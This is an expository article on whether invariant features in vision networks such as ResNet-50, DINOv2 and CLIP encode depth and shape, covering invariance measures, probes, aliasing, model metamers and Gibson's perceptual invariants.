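# Invariant features in neural vision networks and whether they encode three-dimensional scene structure

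## What invariance and three-dimensional structure mean in a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as the name of the main object or the distance to every visible surface. Along the way, it computes numbers or vectors called features. For many purposes, a good network should ignore most of what changes from one photograph to the next. It should recognize a mug, for example, whether the lamp is on or off and whether the mug is on the left or the right of the frame. Training therefore tends to produce features that stay nearly the same when the lighting or the position changes. Researchers call these features invariant.

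But the mug also stands at some distance from the camera, and each part of its surface faces some direction. Whether networks that disregard so much also represent these properties is mostly a question for experiment. Part of the answer is a matter of logic, though, because some kinds of invariance rule out some kinds of three-dimensional information, while others rule out none. The term "invariant features" can therefore be confusing unless it is clear which change the features are invariant to.

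### Networks, layers and features

Each layer of a network takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. In a convolutional network, the older of two common designs, a layer slides a set of small filters across its input, using the same weights at every position, and records how strongly each filter responds there. One filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, so a layer with C filters and a grid of H by W positions outputs H × W × C numbers.

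The newer design, the vision transformer, works on patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turned each square into a vector by taking learned weighted sums of its pixel values. A 224-by-224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 such vectors. To each they added a learned vector that marks its position. They also put an extra vector at the front, the class token, which isn't tied to any patch and comes to represent the whole image. In every layer, each vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others (self-attention), and then a small network processes each vector separately. The smallest version in the paper has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Depth varies across an image, so researchers looking for it will examine the patch features. They often measure invariance on the class token alone,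 and findings about the class token need not hold for the patch features, or vice versa.

What the features contain depends heavily on the training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used class labels to train their network to name the category of each image. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used self-supervised training, which needs no labels. A "student" network learned from 142 million images to match the output of a slowly updated "teacher" copy on different crops of the same image, and to predict the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to match each image in a batch with its text. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to produce a picture that fits a text description. Wang, Chen and colleagues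 (2025), in *VGGT*, used multi-view prediction, training a network to take several images of one scene and output the camera positions, depth maps and matching points together. Only the last of these five regimes has depth among its training targets, so any encoding of depth in the other four would be a by-product.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, g for a transformation, gx for the transformed image and f for the function that takes an image to a feature. The feature is invariant to g if, for every image x,

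f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if

f(gx) = r(g)f(x),

where r(g) is a fixed operation on features that depends on g and is the same for every image. Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025), in *EquiCaps*, give the definitions in this form and treat invariance as the special case in which r(g) does nothing at all.

If an image shifts ten pixels to the right, the feature map of a convolutional layer also shifts ten pixels to the right (ignoring the borders, and layers that skip positions). Here r(g) is the same shift applied to the map, so the map is equivariant. The average of the map over all its positions does not change when the map shifts, so it is invariant, and it contains no information about where the filter responded. Convolutional networks have the shift property built into each layer, but vision transformers mostly do not, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, and have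 to learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

The operation r(g) need not resemble g. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature map that shifts when the image rotates. It also mentions that if f loses no information, some r(g) always exists, because one can undo f, transform the image and apply f again. Finding that some r(g) exists is therefore less interesting than finding a simple one.

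*What DINO saw* (2026) contains a small test of this kind on DINOv2. The experimenters transformed an image, extracted the grid of patch features, applied the reverse transformation to the grid, and then had a linear classifier label each region with an object class. The score (the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect) was 0.762 on untouched images and 0.760 after a shift with wrap-around at the edges. It fell to 0.476 for images turned upside down and to 0.456 for a quarter turn. The features therefore follow a shift well but a flip or a rotation badly, at least if r(g) only rearranges the grid. A more complicated r(g) might do better, but the experimenters did not look for one.

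Changes to the scene are harder to handle than changes to the image. When the camera moves around a mug, part of the surface comes into view that was hidden in the first image, so the first image no longer determines gx. The definitions still work if x is the scene and f includes taking the photograph. But exact equivariance is then impossible in general, because no operation on the features of the first photograph can supply what it did not show.

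### Measuring approximate invariance

Trained networks rarely satisfy f(gx) = f(x) exactly, so in practice researchers measure how far they deviate from it. The size of a feature's change is meaningful only relative to how much the feature normally varies. A feature that ranges over 1,000 units and changes by 5 when the image rotates is close to invariant, while one that ranges over 0.1 and changes by 0.05 is not. Researchers therefore usually divide the change under the transformation by the change between unrelated images.

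Quiroga and colleagues measure the invariance of each individual activation in a network. They take a set of images and several transformed versions of each, compute the variance across the versions of one image, and average over images. They then compute the variance across images under one transformation, average over transformations, and divide the first average by the second. A ratio of 0 means exact invariance. They call a feature approximately invariant if its ratio is below 1, which means that it varies less when the transformation changes than when the image changes. At 0.5, images account for twice as much variance as transformations, but Quiroga and colleagues concede that no proper theory gives such values a deeper meaning. A dead unit, which outputs the same number for every input, is perfectly invariant but useless. Its ratio is 0/0, which they set to 1 by convention.

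Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, applied the same idea to whole feature vectors. They passed microscope images of colon tissue through seven networks, measured the distance between the features of each image and those of its transformed copy, and divided by the average distance to a random other image. None of the networks was fully invariant to any of the transformations, but in all of them the transformed copy lay closer to the original than a random image did. Colour changes moved the features more than flips and crops did. In the one network trained on everyday photographs, turning an image upside down moved the features more than mirroring it, which makes sense because photographs have a right way up and microscope slides don't. However, that network may produce similar features for all colon tissue, which would shrink the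 average distance between unrelated images and make the network seem less invariant than it is.

Comparisons of feature similarity between networks are less reliable without a baseline, such as the similarity between unrelated images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the similarity between the features of an image and those of its rotated copy falls as the rotation angle increases in every network tested, most steeply in DINOv2. But if two unrelated photographs have a similarity of 0.8 in one network and 0.1 in another, the same fall means different things in the two networks.

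An older approach measures invariance using only a classifier's labels. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) look for the smallest geometric transformation of an image that changes its label, and score a classifier as more invariant if that transformation is larger. They found that two classifiers of similar accuracy can have different scores. However, the score doesn't show whether the features are invariant, because they can change a lot while the label stays the same.

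### Depth, surface normals and the point of view

Depth is the distance from the camera to the visible surface at a given pixel. Many data sets, and the example below, use only the component of that distance along the camera's viewing axis. The surface normal at a point is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface there, and it gives the surface's orientation.

Suppose the camera sits at the origin, with x and y running across the view and z pointing away from the camera. A flat surface such as a wall then has the equation

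z = ax + by + c.

A step of one unit in x along the wall changes z by a, so (1, 0, a) is a direction within the wall, and (0, 1, b) is another for the same reason. The vector (−a, −b, 1) is perpendicular to both, since its dot products with them are −a + a = 0 and −b + b = 0. Dividing it by its length, √(a² + b² + 1), gives the surface normal. Some conventions flip all the signs so that the normal points towards the camera. The wall faces the camera squarely when a and b are both zero, and recedes to one side at 45 degrees when a = 1 and b = 0.

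The normal does not depend on the constant c, but depth does. The pixel at image position (u, v) corresponds to the ray x = uz, y = vz, and substituting this into the equation gives z = c/(1 − au − bv). Doubling c doubles the depth at every pixel without changing the normal. If the markings on the wall also double in size, the photograph stays the same. Wang and colleagues state the general fact that rescaling a whole scene leaves its images unchanged. This is why orientation is easier to determine from a single image than absolute depth, unless the image contains objects of familiar size.

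Depth and normals, as defined here, are viewer-centred, so both change when the observer steps to the side, even though the wall has not moved. An object-centred description uses a frame fixed to the object. For example, a mug's handle is halfway up its side from every viewpoint. (David Marr's theory of vision goes from viewer-centred surfaces to object-centred shape, while James Gibson looked for quantities that stay constant as the observer moves.) VGGT outputs something between the two kinds of description, a "point map" that gives each pixel three coordinates in the frame of the first camera, whichever image the pixel belongs to. Wang and colleagues call it viewpoint invariant. This is true across the images of one set, but all the coordinates change if a different photograph comes first.

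In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) require the features of a network with "3D awareness" to encode the depth and orientation of visible surfaces and to represent the same surface point consistently in different views. These requirements are in tension because depth and orientation change when the camera moves, while consistency requires a point's features to stay the same. A patch vector of 768 numbers can hold both kinds of information, but no single number in it can be completely stable across views and also encode depth.

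### What exact invariance discards

Suppose a feature f is exactly invariant to all rotations g of an object, so that f(gx) = f(x). Any further calculation p then gives p(f(gx)) = p(f(x)), the same answer for every rotation. No calculation can therefore recover from f which rotation took place, and the best estimate is the guess one would make without f. Later layers cannot recover the rotation either if f is all they receive. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) states this as a proposition that exact invariance in an early layer persists in all later ones.

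A feature that encodes the tilt of a surface must vary with tilt. It may well be invariant to lighting or texture, and ideally it would be, because neither affects the tilt. A feature that is invariant to viewpoint may encode an object's shape, but it cannot encode the object's pose, which is how the object is turned relative to the camera.

The wall is an intermediate case. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis rotates the pair (a, b) but leaves a² + b² unchanged. The cosine of the angle between the wall and the image plane is 1/√(a² + b² + 1), so a feature invariant to image rotation can still encode how steeply the wall recedes, but not in which direction. The wall's normal is equivariant, since it turns with the camera.

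Real networks are only approximately invariant, so the argument does not fully apply to them. A feature may change very little under rotation but in a regular way that a later calculation can amplify, so a ratio of 0.1 on the scale of Quiroga and colleagues does not limit how much someone can recover about the rotation. Konstantinou and colleagues tested this on 3DIEBench, a collection of rendered objects with known rotations. They measured R², the share of the variation in rotation that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Predictions from the features of VICReg and SimCLR, two methods whose training rewards giving different views of an object the same features, still reached an R² of 0.45 and 0.52 respectively. A network trained directly to predict rotation reached 0.77.

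*seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) used the same benchmark and reported lower values for VICReg (0.20) and SimCLR (0.35). A third invariance method, BYOL, scored 0.12. The paper's own network, which receives the rotation between successive views as an extra input during training, reached 0.71. The two papers' figures for the same methods differ widely, presumably because of differences in training and in how the rotation is read out, so neither set should be treated as a fixed property of the methods. In both papers, though, networks trained for invariance could still retain a fair amount of information about pose.

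### Reading out and using

Those R² values come from probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as rotation or depth, from the frozen features of a trained network. "Frozen" means that the network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For depth, it predicts w · h + k, where h is a patch's feature vector, and training adjusts only w and k. El Banani and colleagues explain that freezing matters because, if the whole network were retrained to predict depth, a good score could mean either that it already represented depth or that its old weights were a good starting point for learning it.

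Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. A linear probe will miss a property that the features encode nonlinearly. El Banani and colleagues saw no reason why depth should be encoded linearly, so they chose a larger probe that draws on several layers. But a larger probe could compute part of the answer itself. A large enough probe trained on raw pixels would be a depth network, and its success would show nothing about the features of the network being studied. Probe scores are therefore most informative when compared with scores from the same probe on another network or layer.

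Even a perfect probe score shows only that depth can be read out of the features, not that the network uses it. Suppose that depth lies along one direction of the feature vector in the eighth layer, and that all the later weights that would pick up this direction are zero. A probe on the eighth layer would predict depth without error, but depth would have no effect on the network's output.

To test whether a network uses information in its features, experimenters have to change the features and observe the output. Any deliberate change of this kind during a run is an intervention. The simplest is an ablation, which removes a component or a direction to see what gets worse. To ablate a direction d of length 1, experimenters replace h with h − (h · d)d, which sets the part of h along d to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Ablating the dead-end direction in the example would make nothing worse.

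Ablations can also mislead. If the network holds the same information in two places, removing one copy may not harm the output, even though the network normally relies on that copy. If the output does get worse, the removed direction may have carried brightness as well as depth. The ablation may also have produced feature vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, causing those layers to fail for reasons unrelated to depth. Removing a random direction of the same size is a first check for this last problem.

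## How trained networks become invariant, and which images and shapes they confuse

A convolutional architecture makes a network partly invariant to shifts of the image, and training on altered copies of each image makes any network partly invariant to those alterations. Trained networks also have invariances that nobody intended. Researchers look for these by building images or objects that look different to people but give a network nearly the same features.

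### Shared weights and pooling

Because a convolutional feature map shifts along with the image, its average over all positions should stay the same. Kunihiko Fukushima relied on this in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, and claimed that shifting a pattern did not affect the final layer's response. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) agree with this reasoning for networks that compute every layer at every position. They trained a small network of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, and found it perfectly invariant to shifts. Its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as that of a similar network that skips positions.

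For larger images, computing every layer at every position takes too much computation, so most networks skip some positions. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every other position in each direction. Max pooling, a common way to shrink a map, keeps the largest value in each small block. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses a row of eight numbers to show how skipping positions breaks the invariance. The row is a loop, so a number shifted off one end comes back at the other.

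| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Largest value of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average of that output | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same, with a blur before skipping | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average of that output | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Max pooling in pairs has two steps. The layer first takes the larger of every two neighbours, at every position, which turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This row still shifts with the input. The layer then keeps every other value, so the result depends on where it starts. The odd positions give 0, 1, 0, 1 and the even ones give 1, 1, 1, 1. Engineers call this error aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films sometimes seem to spin backwards. The standard remedy is to blur the row before skipping values. Zhang's blur replaces each value with a weighted average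 of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This brings the two outputs much closer together, and in this example their averages are identical.

Azulay and Weiss worked out when skipping positions is harmless. Write r(x) for a filter's response at position x, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the positions that the layer keeps. Suppose the kept values are enough to reconstruct the whole map by interpolation:

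r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K = Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) is the same for every i. The left side does not change when the image shifts, so the sum over the kept positions does not change either. By the sampling theorem, the reconstruction is possible if the layer keeps at least two positions for every cycle of the finest detail in the map. Blurring helps because it removes detail that is too fine.

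However, the next nonlinear step can put fine detail back. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a map that contains a single 1. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every other value gives 0, 4, 4, 0, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the 1 sits one position earlier. Both sets of values add up to 8. But if the network then sets every value below 5 to zero, as a layer with a threshold might, the first sum becomes 0 and the second becomes 6. Whether a real network avoids this depends on the weights it has learned.

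This may be why blurring helped less in practice than the theory suggests. Zhang added blurring to ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. He measured how often the network gave two shifted copies of an image the same label. The strongest blur raised this rate by only 2.1 percentage points, though doubling the number of layers raised it by just 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

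Without such a remedy, the architecture guarantees the same output only for shifts by a multiple of the product of all its strides. Azulay and Weiss put this product at 60 for the InceptionResNetV2 network, so exact invariance holds for just one in 3,600 possible shifts (one in 60 horizontally and one in 60 vertically). Vision transformers have the same problem from the start, because cutting an image into 16-pixel patches amounts to a stride of 16.

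### A union of detectors

A unit, meaning a single number in a layer, can also be invariant because it combines detectors for separate cases. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described an image classifier with separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Both fed into a later unit that responded to a dog head facing either way. The earlier units still distinguish the two directions, so a probe might find the direction in their layer but not in a later one.

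The same idea is much older in neuroscience. In the primary visual cortex, simple cells respond to stripes with a certain orientation, width and position, while complex cells respond to the same stripes at any position. A common model of a complex cell uses two filters that differ by a quarter of a cycle. If φ is the phase of the stripes (their position within a cycle, as an angle), one filter gives A cos φ and the other gives A sin φ. The sum of their squares is

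A² cos² φ + A² sin² φ = A²,

whatever the phase. In an earlier model by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, the complex cell pools the responses of many simple cells that prefer different phases, and the invariance is only approximate.

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) looked for invariant units in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Researchers often study a unit by searching for the one image that makes it respond most strongly. For a complex cell, this search would produce a single set of stripes and wouldn't reveal that the cell responds almost as strongly to the same stripes at every other phase. Cadena and colleagues therefore searched for a batch of images that all activate the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible.

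In one fairly early layer, researchers could make the images between 2 and 100 times as different as in an ordinary search while keeping the average response above 90% of its maximum. This was not possible in a network with the same architecture and random weights, so the invariance must be largely learned. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the position or orientation of the lines. Its response did depend on their spacing, which in a photograph depends partly on how far away the grid is. Another unit responded to circular patterns of many colours and sizes, but only in the lower half of its field of view. Units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 showed much less invariance to phase, even though that network had learned the same task, so the task alone does not determine which invariances a network acquires.

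### Training on transformed copies

Networks also learn invariance from examples. A classifier in training usually receives a different random crop of a photograph each time, always with the same label, so weights that give different answers for different crops increase the training error. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR train for invariance directly.

A low training error requires invariance only on the training images. Azulay and Weiss distinguish a fully invariant system, which gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from a partially invariant one, which does so only for patterns similar to those it was trained on. To find out which kind image classifiers are, they shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs from outside the training set by one pixel each and counted how often a network's top label changed. People cannot see the difference between the two images.

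Azulay and Weiss's results depended heavily on how they prepared the images. With ordinary random crops, a shift changed the label for 6% of the photographs in one software library's version of ResNet-50 and 14% in another's. When they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side and placed it on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%. The often-cited figure of 30% comes from tests of this kind, which used small images unlike any in the networks' training data. However, they did not search for the most harmful shift for each image, so these are failure rates for an arbitrary shift.

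They then tested directly whether familiarity was the reason by scoring each photograph on how closely its features matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops. Photographers tend to compose pictures in the same way, so a network trains on few unusual ones. For instance, almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the dog's face.

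Low confidence could explain part of this effect, because a tiny change is enough to swap two labels that are nearly tied. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence predicts stability, but apparently less well than typicality does. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of altered copies of the images. Training with small, shifted images on a black background made the network more stable mainly on images of that kind, and training with enlarged crops helped mainly with enlarged crops. Neither kind of training produced a general invariance to shifts.

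### One-pixel shifts in newer networks

Later networks have learned from far more images than the ones in those experiments. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test with several newer networks, including DINOv2, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs. They cut a 224-by-224 crop out of a 256-by-256 image and moved the crop by one pixel, so one column of pixels disappeared on one side and a new one appeared on the other. A slight turn of the camera has a similar effect.

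They tested random one-pixel shifts and the worst one-pixel shift of each image, recording whether the label changed and whether the features changed enough to alter the image's nearest neighbour among 1,300 other images of the same class. The table, calculated from their consistency scores, gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet images whose label or nearest neighbour changed.

| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
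|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can change the representation of about 40% of images (last column). Labels change much less often. With DINOv2's features, a random shift changes the label of one image in 42, less than half as often as with ResNet-50. OpenCLIP's labels are no more stable than ResNet-50's, so a huge training set does not by itself solve the problem.

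The nearest-neighbour test is also strict. If several of the 1,300 golf ball pictures are almost equally close to the original, a very small change in the features can alter which one is nearest. The test therefore shows that the features are not exactly invariant, but it does not measure how far they moved. The ratio that Quiroga and colleagues use would be more informative, because it compares the change under a transformation with the variation between images.

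The AFC network, in the last row of the table, avoids aliasing by design and is exactly invariant to shifts that wrap around at the edges. It is by far the most stable, but its nearest neighbour still changes for 10% of the images under the worst shift. The proof of its invariance does not cover the new column of pixels that appears when a camera turns.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. A fixed rule scores every crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring crop goes into the network. Two images that differ by a small shift have most of their crops in common, so the rule usually selects the same one from both. The rule works without locating the object, even when it scores crops with a filter of random numbers. For DINOv2, this random filter reduces the share of images whose nearest neighbour changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 38% to 5%, and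 lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Images that match in a network's features

All these tests begin with a transformation that the experimenters chose, so they cannot reveal invariances that nobody thought to test, but model metamers can. The term comes from research on human vision, in which metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of coloured light, that people cannot tell apart.

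Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for a range of image classifiers and for speech-recognition networks. They passed a photograph through a network and recorded the features at one layer. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image by gradient descent until its features at that layer nearly matched the recorded ones. They accepted the result only if the match, on three measures, was much closer than between random pairs of training images, and if the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph. Later layers receive their input only from the matched layer, so their features match as well.

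Participants then saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Metamers from the early layers tend to look much like the original photographs, and people could recognise them. Recognition worsened with each stage of the network, and for the last layers it was close to chance, which is about 6% with 16 options. Many of these last-layer metamers look like noise, but the networks classified them as well as the photographs. This happened in all ten standard classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested, five of which were trained on especially large collections of images.

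Training on class labels does not explain why the metamers are hard for people to recognise, because four self-supervised networks gave similar results. Too much reliance on texture does not explain it either. Some networks are trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in the photographs with those of other pictures so that only shape is a useful guide to the class. These networks depend more on shape, but people found their metamers just as hard to recognise.

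Adversarial training makes a small change to each training image, designed to make the network misclassify it, and teaches the network the correct label anyway. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way much more often than those of networks trained without it, though still not as well as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size brought no such benefit. Robustness to adversarial changes does not seem to explain the improvement, however. Feather and colleagues compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One blurred its features before sampling them at fewer positions, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the blurring network's metamers more often.

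A network's metamers tended to be recognisable to people if other networks could also recognise them. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network rather than required by the task. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), Boehm and colleagues tried to exclude such invariances by searching for images that match the original in several networks at once. An image that matched exactly in all the networks could differ from the original only in ways that they all ignore, so any remaining differences are more likely to reflect a common property of such networks.

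Metamers that look like noise are strong evidence that a network's late layers ignore differences that matter to people, and this excess invariance can itself cause errors. But they don't show that the network would confuse two ordinary photographs. A vast number of images may match a given photograph, and a search that starts from noise will tend to end at a noisy one. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, the metamers of a standard network became more recognisable, though less so than those of an adversarially trained one. Noise also doesn't depict a surface, so these metamers cannot show whether a network distinguishes one three-dimensional shape from another.

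### Shapes that match in a network's features

Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, deal with this problem by adjusting an object instead of the pixels, so every image in the search is a picture of a possible object. They use a differentiable renderer, a program that simulates how light travels through a scene to compute a picture of it, and can also compute how the picture would change if any part of the scene changed slightly. The search can then follow the error back from the network's features to the pixels, and from the pixels to the object's shape.

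The targets were a dragon, a dog, a statue of a lion, and Suzanne, a monkey's head that comes with the modelling program Blender. Each search began with a sphere made of triangles, with 16,000 corner points in total. The renderer drew the sphere and the target from the same camera positions (25 for most objects), with the same lighting and the same plain, matte surface. The network received each picture separately. The search then moved the sphere's corner points to make the network's features for the two objects more similar, for up to 500 passes through all the views. It occasionally divided the triangles into smaller ones so finer details could form.

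Beilharz and Wallis tested six networks: ResNet-50, a version of it trained on Stylized ImageNet, DINOv2, CLIP, VGG, and LPIPS, which uses VGG's features to predict how similar two images look to people. For most of the networks, they measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors a and b,

a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

A search like this never reaches a similarity of exactly 1, so they set a threshold for success. For each object and lighting, they ran the same search to match the pixels instead of the features. The resulting shape looked very much like the target, and they used the similarity between its features and the target's in each network as the threshold for that network. They called a shape from the feature-based search a metamer if its similarity was at least that high.

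By this criterion, Beilharz and Wallis report 15 metamers and 56 non-metamers for shape in their text. Their table lists 57 non-metamers, which gives the expected total of 72 runs for four objects, three lightings and six networks. In a similar experiment on materials, the shape stayed fixed and the search adjusted properties such as colour and roughness. The text reports 21 metamers and 4 non-metamers for this experiment, while the table lists 20 and 4, which gives the expected total of 24 runs for four materials and six networks. These counts are from the first version of the paper. Beilharz and Wallis revised it in February 2026 and describe the change as an added appendix with more figures.

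In most of the 15 metamers, the recovered shape probably resembles the target, so they are not clear cases of a network confusing two shapes. Seven are from VGG, seven from LPIPS and one from ResNet-50. VGG and LPIPS combine features from several layers, including early ones that retain a lot of detail, so a shape that matches in all of them is likely to resemble the target. Beilharz and Wallis say that one LPIPS dragon looks the same as the pixel-based result. (They call it a metamer in the text, although in the table it falls just short of the criterion, at 0.973 against 0.977.) If a search recovers the target almost perfectly, the features must contain a good deal of information about its shape. Showing that a network confuses shapes requires a close match in features together with a large difference in shape, and the tables don't include how far the recovered shapes are from the targets.

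The materials have a similar problem, because different combinations of settings can give a surface the same appearance. Two materials may therefore count as physically different even though their pictures are nearly identical. Three of the four failures were also within 0.003 of the criterion, so the division into metamers and non-metamers means little for those cases.

### Did ResNet-50 confuse a blob with a dragon?

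In a lighting called Garden, the search produced a spiky blob that did not look like a dragon, yet its ResNet-50 features had a similarity of 0.972 to the dragon's. Beilharz and Wallis conclude that a wide range of shapes are equivalent for this network.

This conclusion may be right, but the experiment does not establish it. One reason is that the blob missed the criterion. The pixel-based shape, which did look like a dragon, reached 0.994. Its features were about 6 degrees from the dragon's, while the blob's were about 14 degrees away. Beilharz and Wallis acknowledge the miss but consider the two values close.

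In another lighting, Skybox, the ResNet dragon did meet the criterion, but with a lower similarity of 0.953, because the pixel-based search did worse there and reached only 0.945. Similarly, one VGG dragon counts as a metamer at 0.578, while another, in different lighting, fails at 0.934. A shape can therefore meet the criterion either because the feature-based search did well or because the pixel-based search did badly.

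Whether 0.972 is a close match depends on how similar the features of unrelated objects are. ResNet-50's features at this layer are never negative, so their cosine similarities can't fall below zero and tend to be high. Both objects also appear in front of the same background, which Beilharz and Wallis did not mask, and this should raise the similarity further. The version of the network trained on Stylized ImageNet reached a best similarity of 0.998 in all 12 shape runs. In one of the dog runs, it reached that value in the first pass through the views, after at most 25 adjustments to the sphere. If a barely altered sphere scores 0.998 against a dog, a high score is almost no evidence that the shapes are similar. Beilharz and Wallis had expected this network to recover shapes better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but with scores like these the experiment can't show whether it does.

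The paper does make the necessary comparison, using 1,000 random objects, but the example it presents is for LPIPS, where the random objects scored clearly lower than the reconstructions. The blob is a remarkable find if random objects typically score 0.8 against the dragon in ResNet-50. If they typically score 0.97, ResNet-50 represents the blob as no more like the dragon than a random object is.

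As a second piece of evidence, Beilharz and Wallis measured the similarity between the features of every pair of views, separately for the dragon and the blob. The similarities for the two objects had a correlation of 0.67. But the camera positions and backgrounds were the same for both objects. Two views with similar backgrounds will tend to have similar features whichever object is in front, so a sphere might also produce a substantial correlation.

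The search itself is another source of doubt. In each of the 57 failed runs, the pixel-based search had already found a shape whose features were closer to the target's than anything the feature-based search found. For example, DINOv2 reached only 0.711 for the dog in the Garden lighting, although the pixel-based shape scored 0.957. Such a failure does not show that DINOv2 represents shape poorly, or that it distinguishes the dog from all other shapes, because a more effective search might find a metamer that looks nothing like a dog. The search that produced the spiky blob also stopped before reaching the best match available.

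The same objection applies to Beilharz and Wallis's broader suggestion that perhaps no current network has a human-like concept of dragons. They expect that one that did would lead the search to a family of dragon-like shapes, but a search that gets stuck could produce blobs even with such a network. They name local minima as a possible reason for the failures, along with the unfamiliarity of rendered objects seen from below.

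Searching in the other direction would avoid much of this difficulty. The search could start with the dragon, where the features match perfectly, and change the shape as much as possible while keeping the features almost unchanged, much as Cadena and colleagues did with images for single units. If this turned the dragon into a blob, it would be good evidence of a confusion, but only at the layer tested. The ResNet-50 features in this experiment come from the last layer before the classifier, which averages over all positions in the image, and earlier layers could still distinguish the two shapes.

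## What a view-independent measurement can say about shape: Gibson, Marr and a proof

The search for a dragon's metamers could reveal only which shapes one network confuses, and another network might tell them apart. A proof from the early 1990s gives a more general result. It shows that if a measurement on a single picture has the same value from every viewpoint, it must have the same value for all objects, unless something restricts what the objects can be. The proof bears on an older dispute about human vision that began with the psychologist James Gibson.

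### Invariants for a moving observer

Gibson noticed that the light reaching people's eyes changes as they move, while their surroundings look stable. He proposed that some quantities in this light stay constant because they depend on permanent properties of the environment, and that perceivers pick up these quantities, which he called invariants. Many invariants extend over time, so a snapshot does not contain them. According to the lecture slides *Theories of perception*, Gibson thought it unnatural to look with one motionless eye and dismissed the illusions that arise from doing so.

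During the Second World War, Gibson led research on pilot training for the US Army Air Force. He and his colleagues mounted a camera in the nose of an aeroplane and traced how points on the ground moved across the picture during a landing. The points stream outwards from a single place, which marks the direction of travel. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, gives the equation for this movement:

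ω = V sin β / d,

where ω is the angular speed of a point, V is the observer's speed, d is the distance to the point and β is the angle between the point and the direction of travel.

Suppose someone walks at 1 metre per second between two trees, one 2 metres away on the left and the other 4 metres away on the right, both 30 degrees from the direction of travel. Each tree's angular speed is the walking speed times sin 30°, divided by the tree's distance, so the nearer tree moves across the view at 0.25 radians per second and the farther one at 0.125. If the person walks twice as fast, both angular speeds double and their ratio stays at 2. The ratio is therefore invariant to walking speed and encodes relative depth. It does not encode absolute depth, because doubling all the distances as well as the walking speed would leave every angular speed unchanged. This calculation assumes that the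 trees stand still and the eyes do not rotate.

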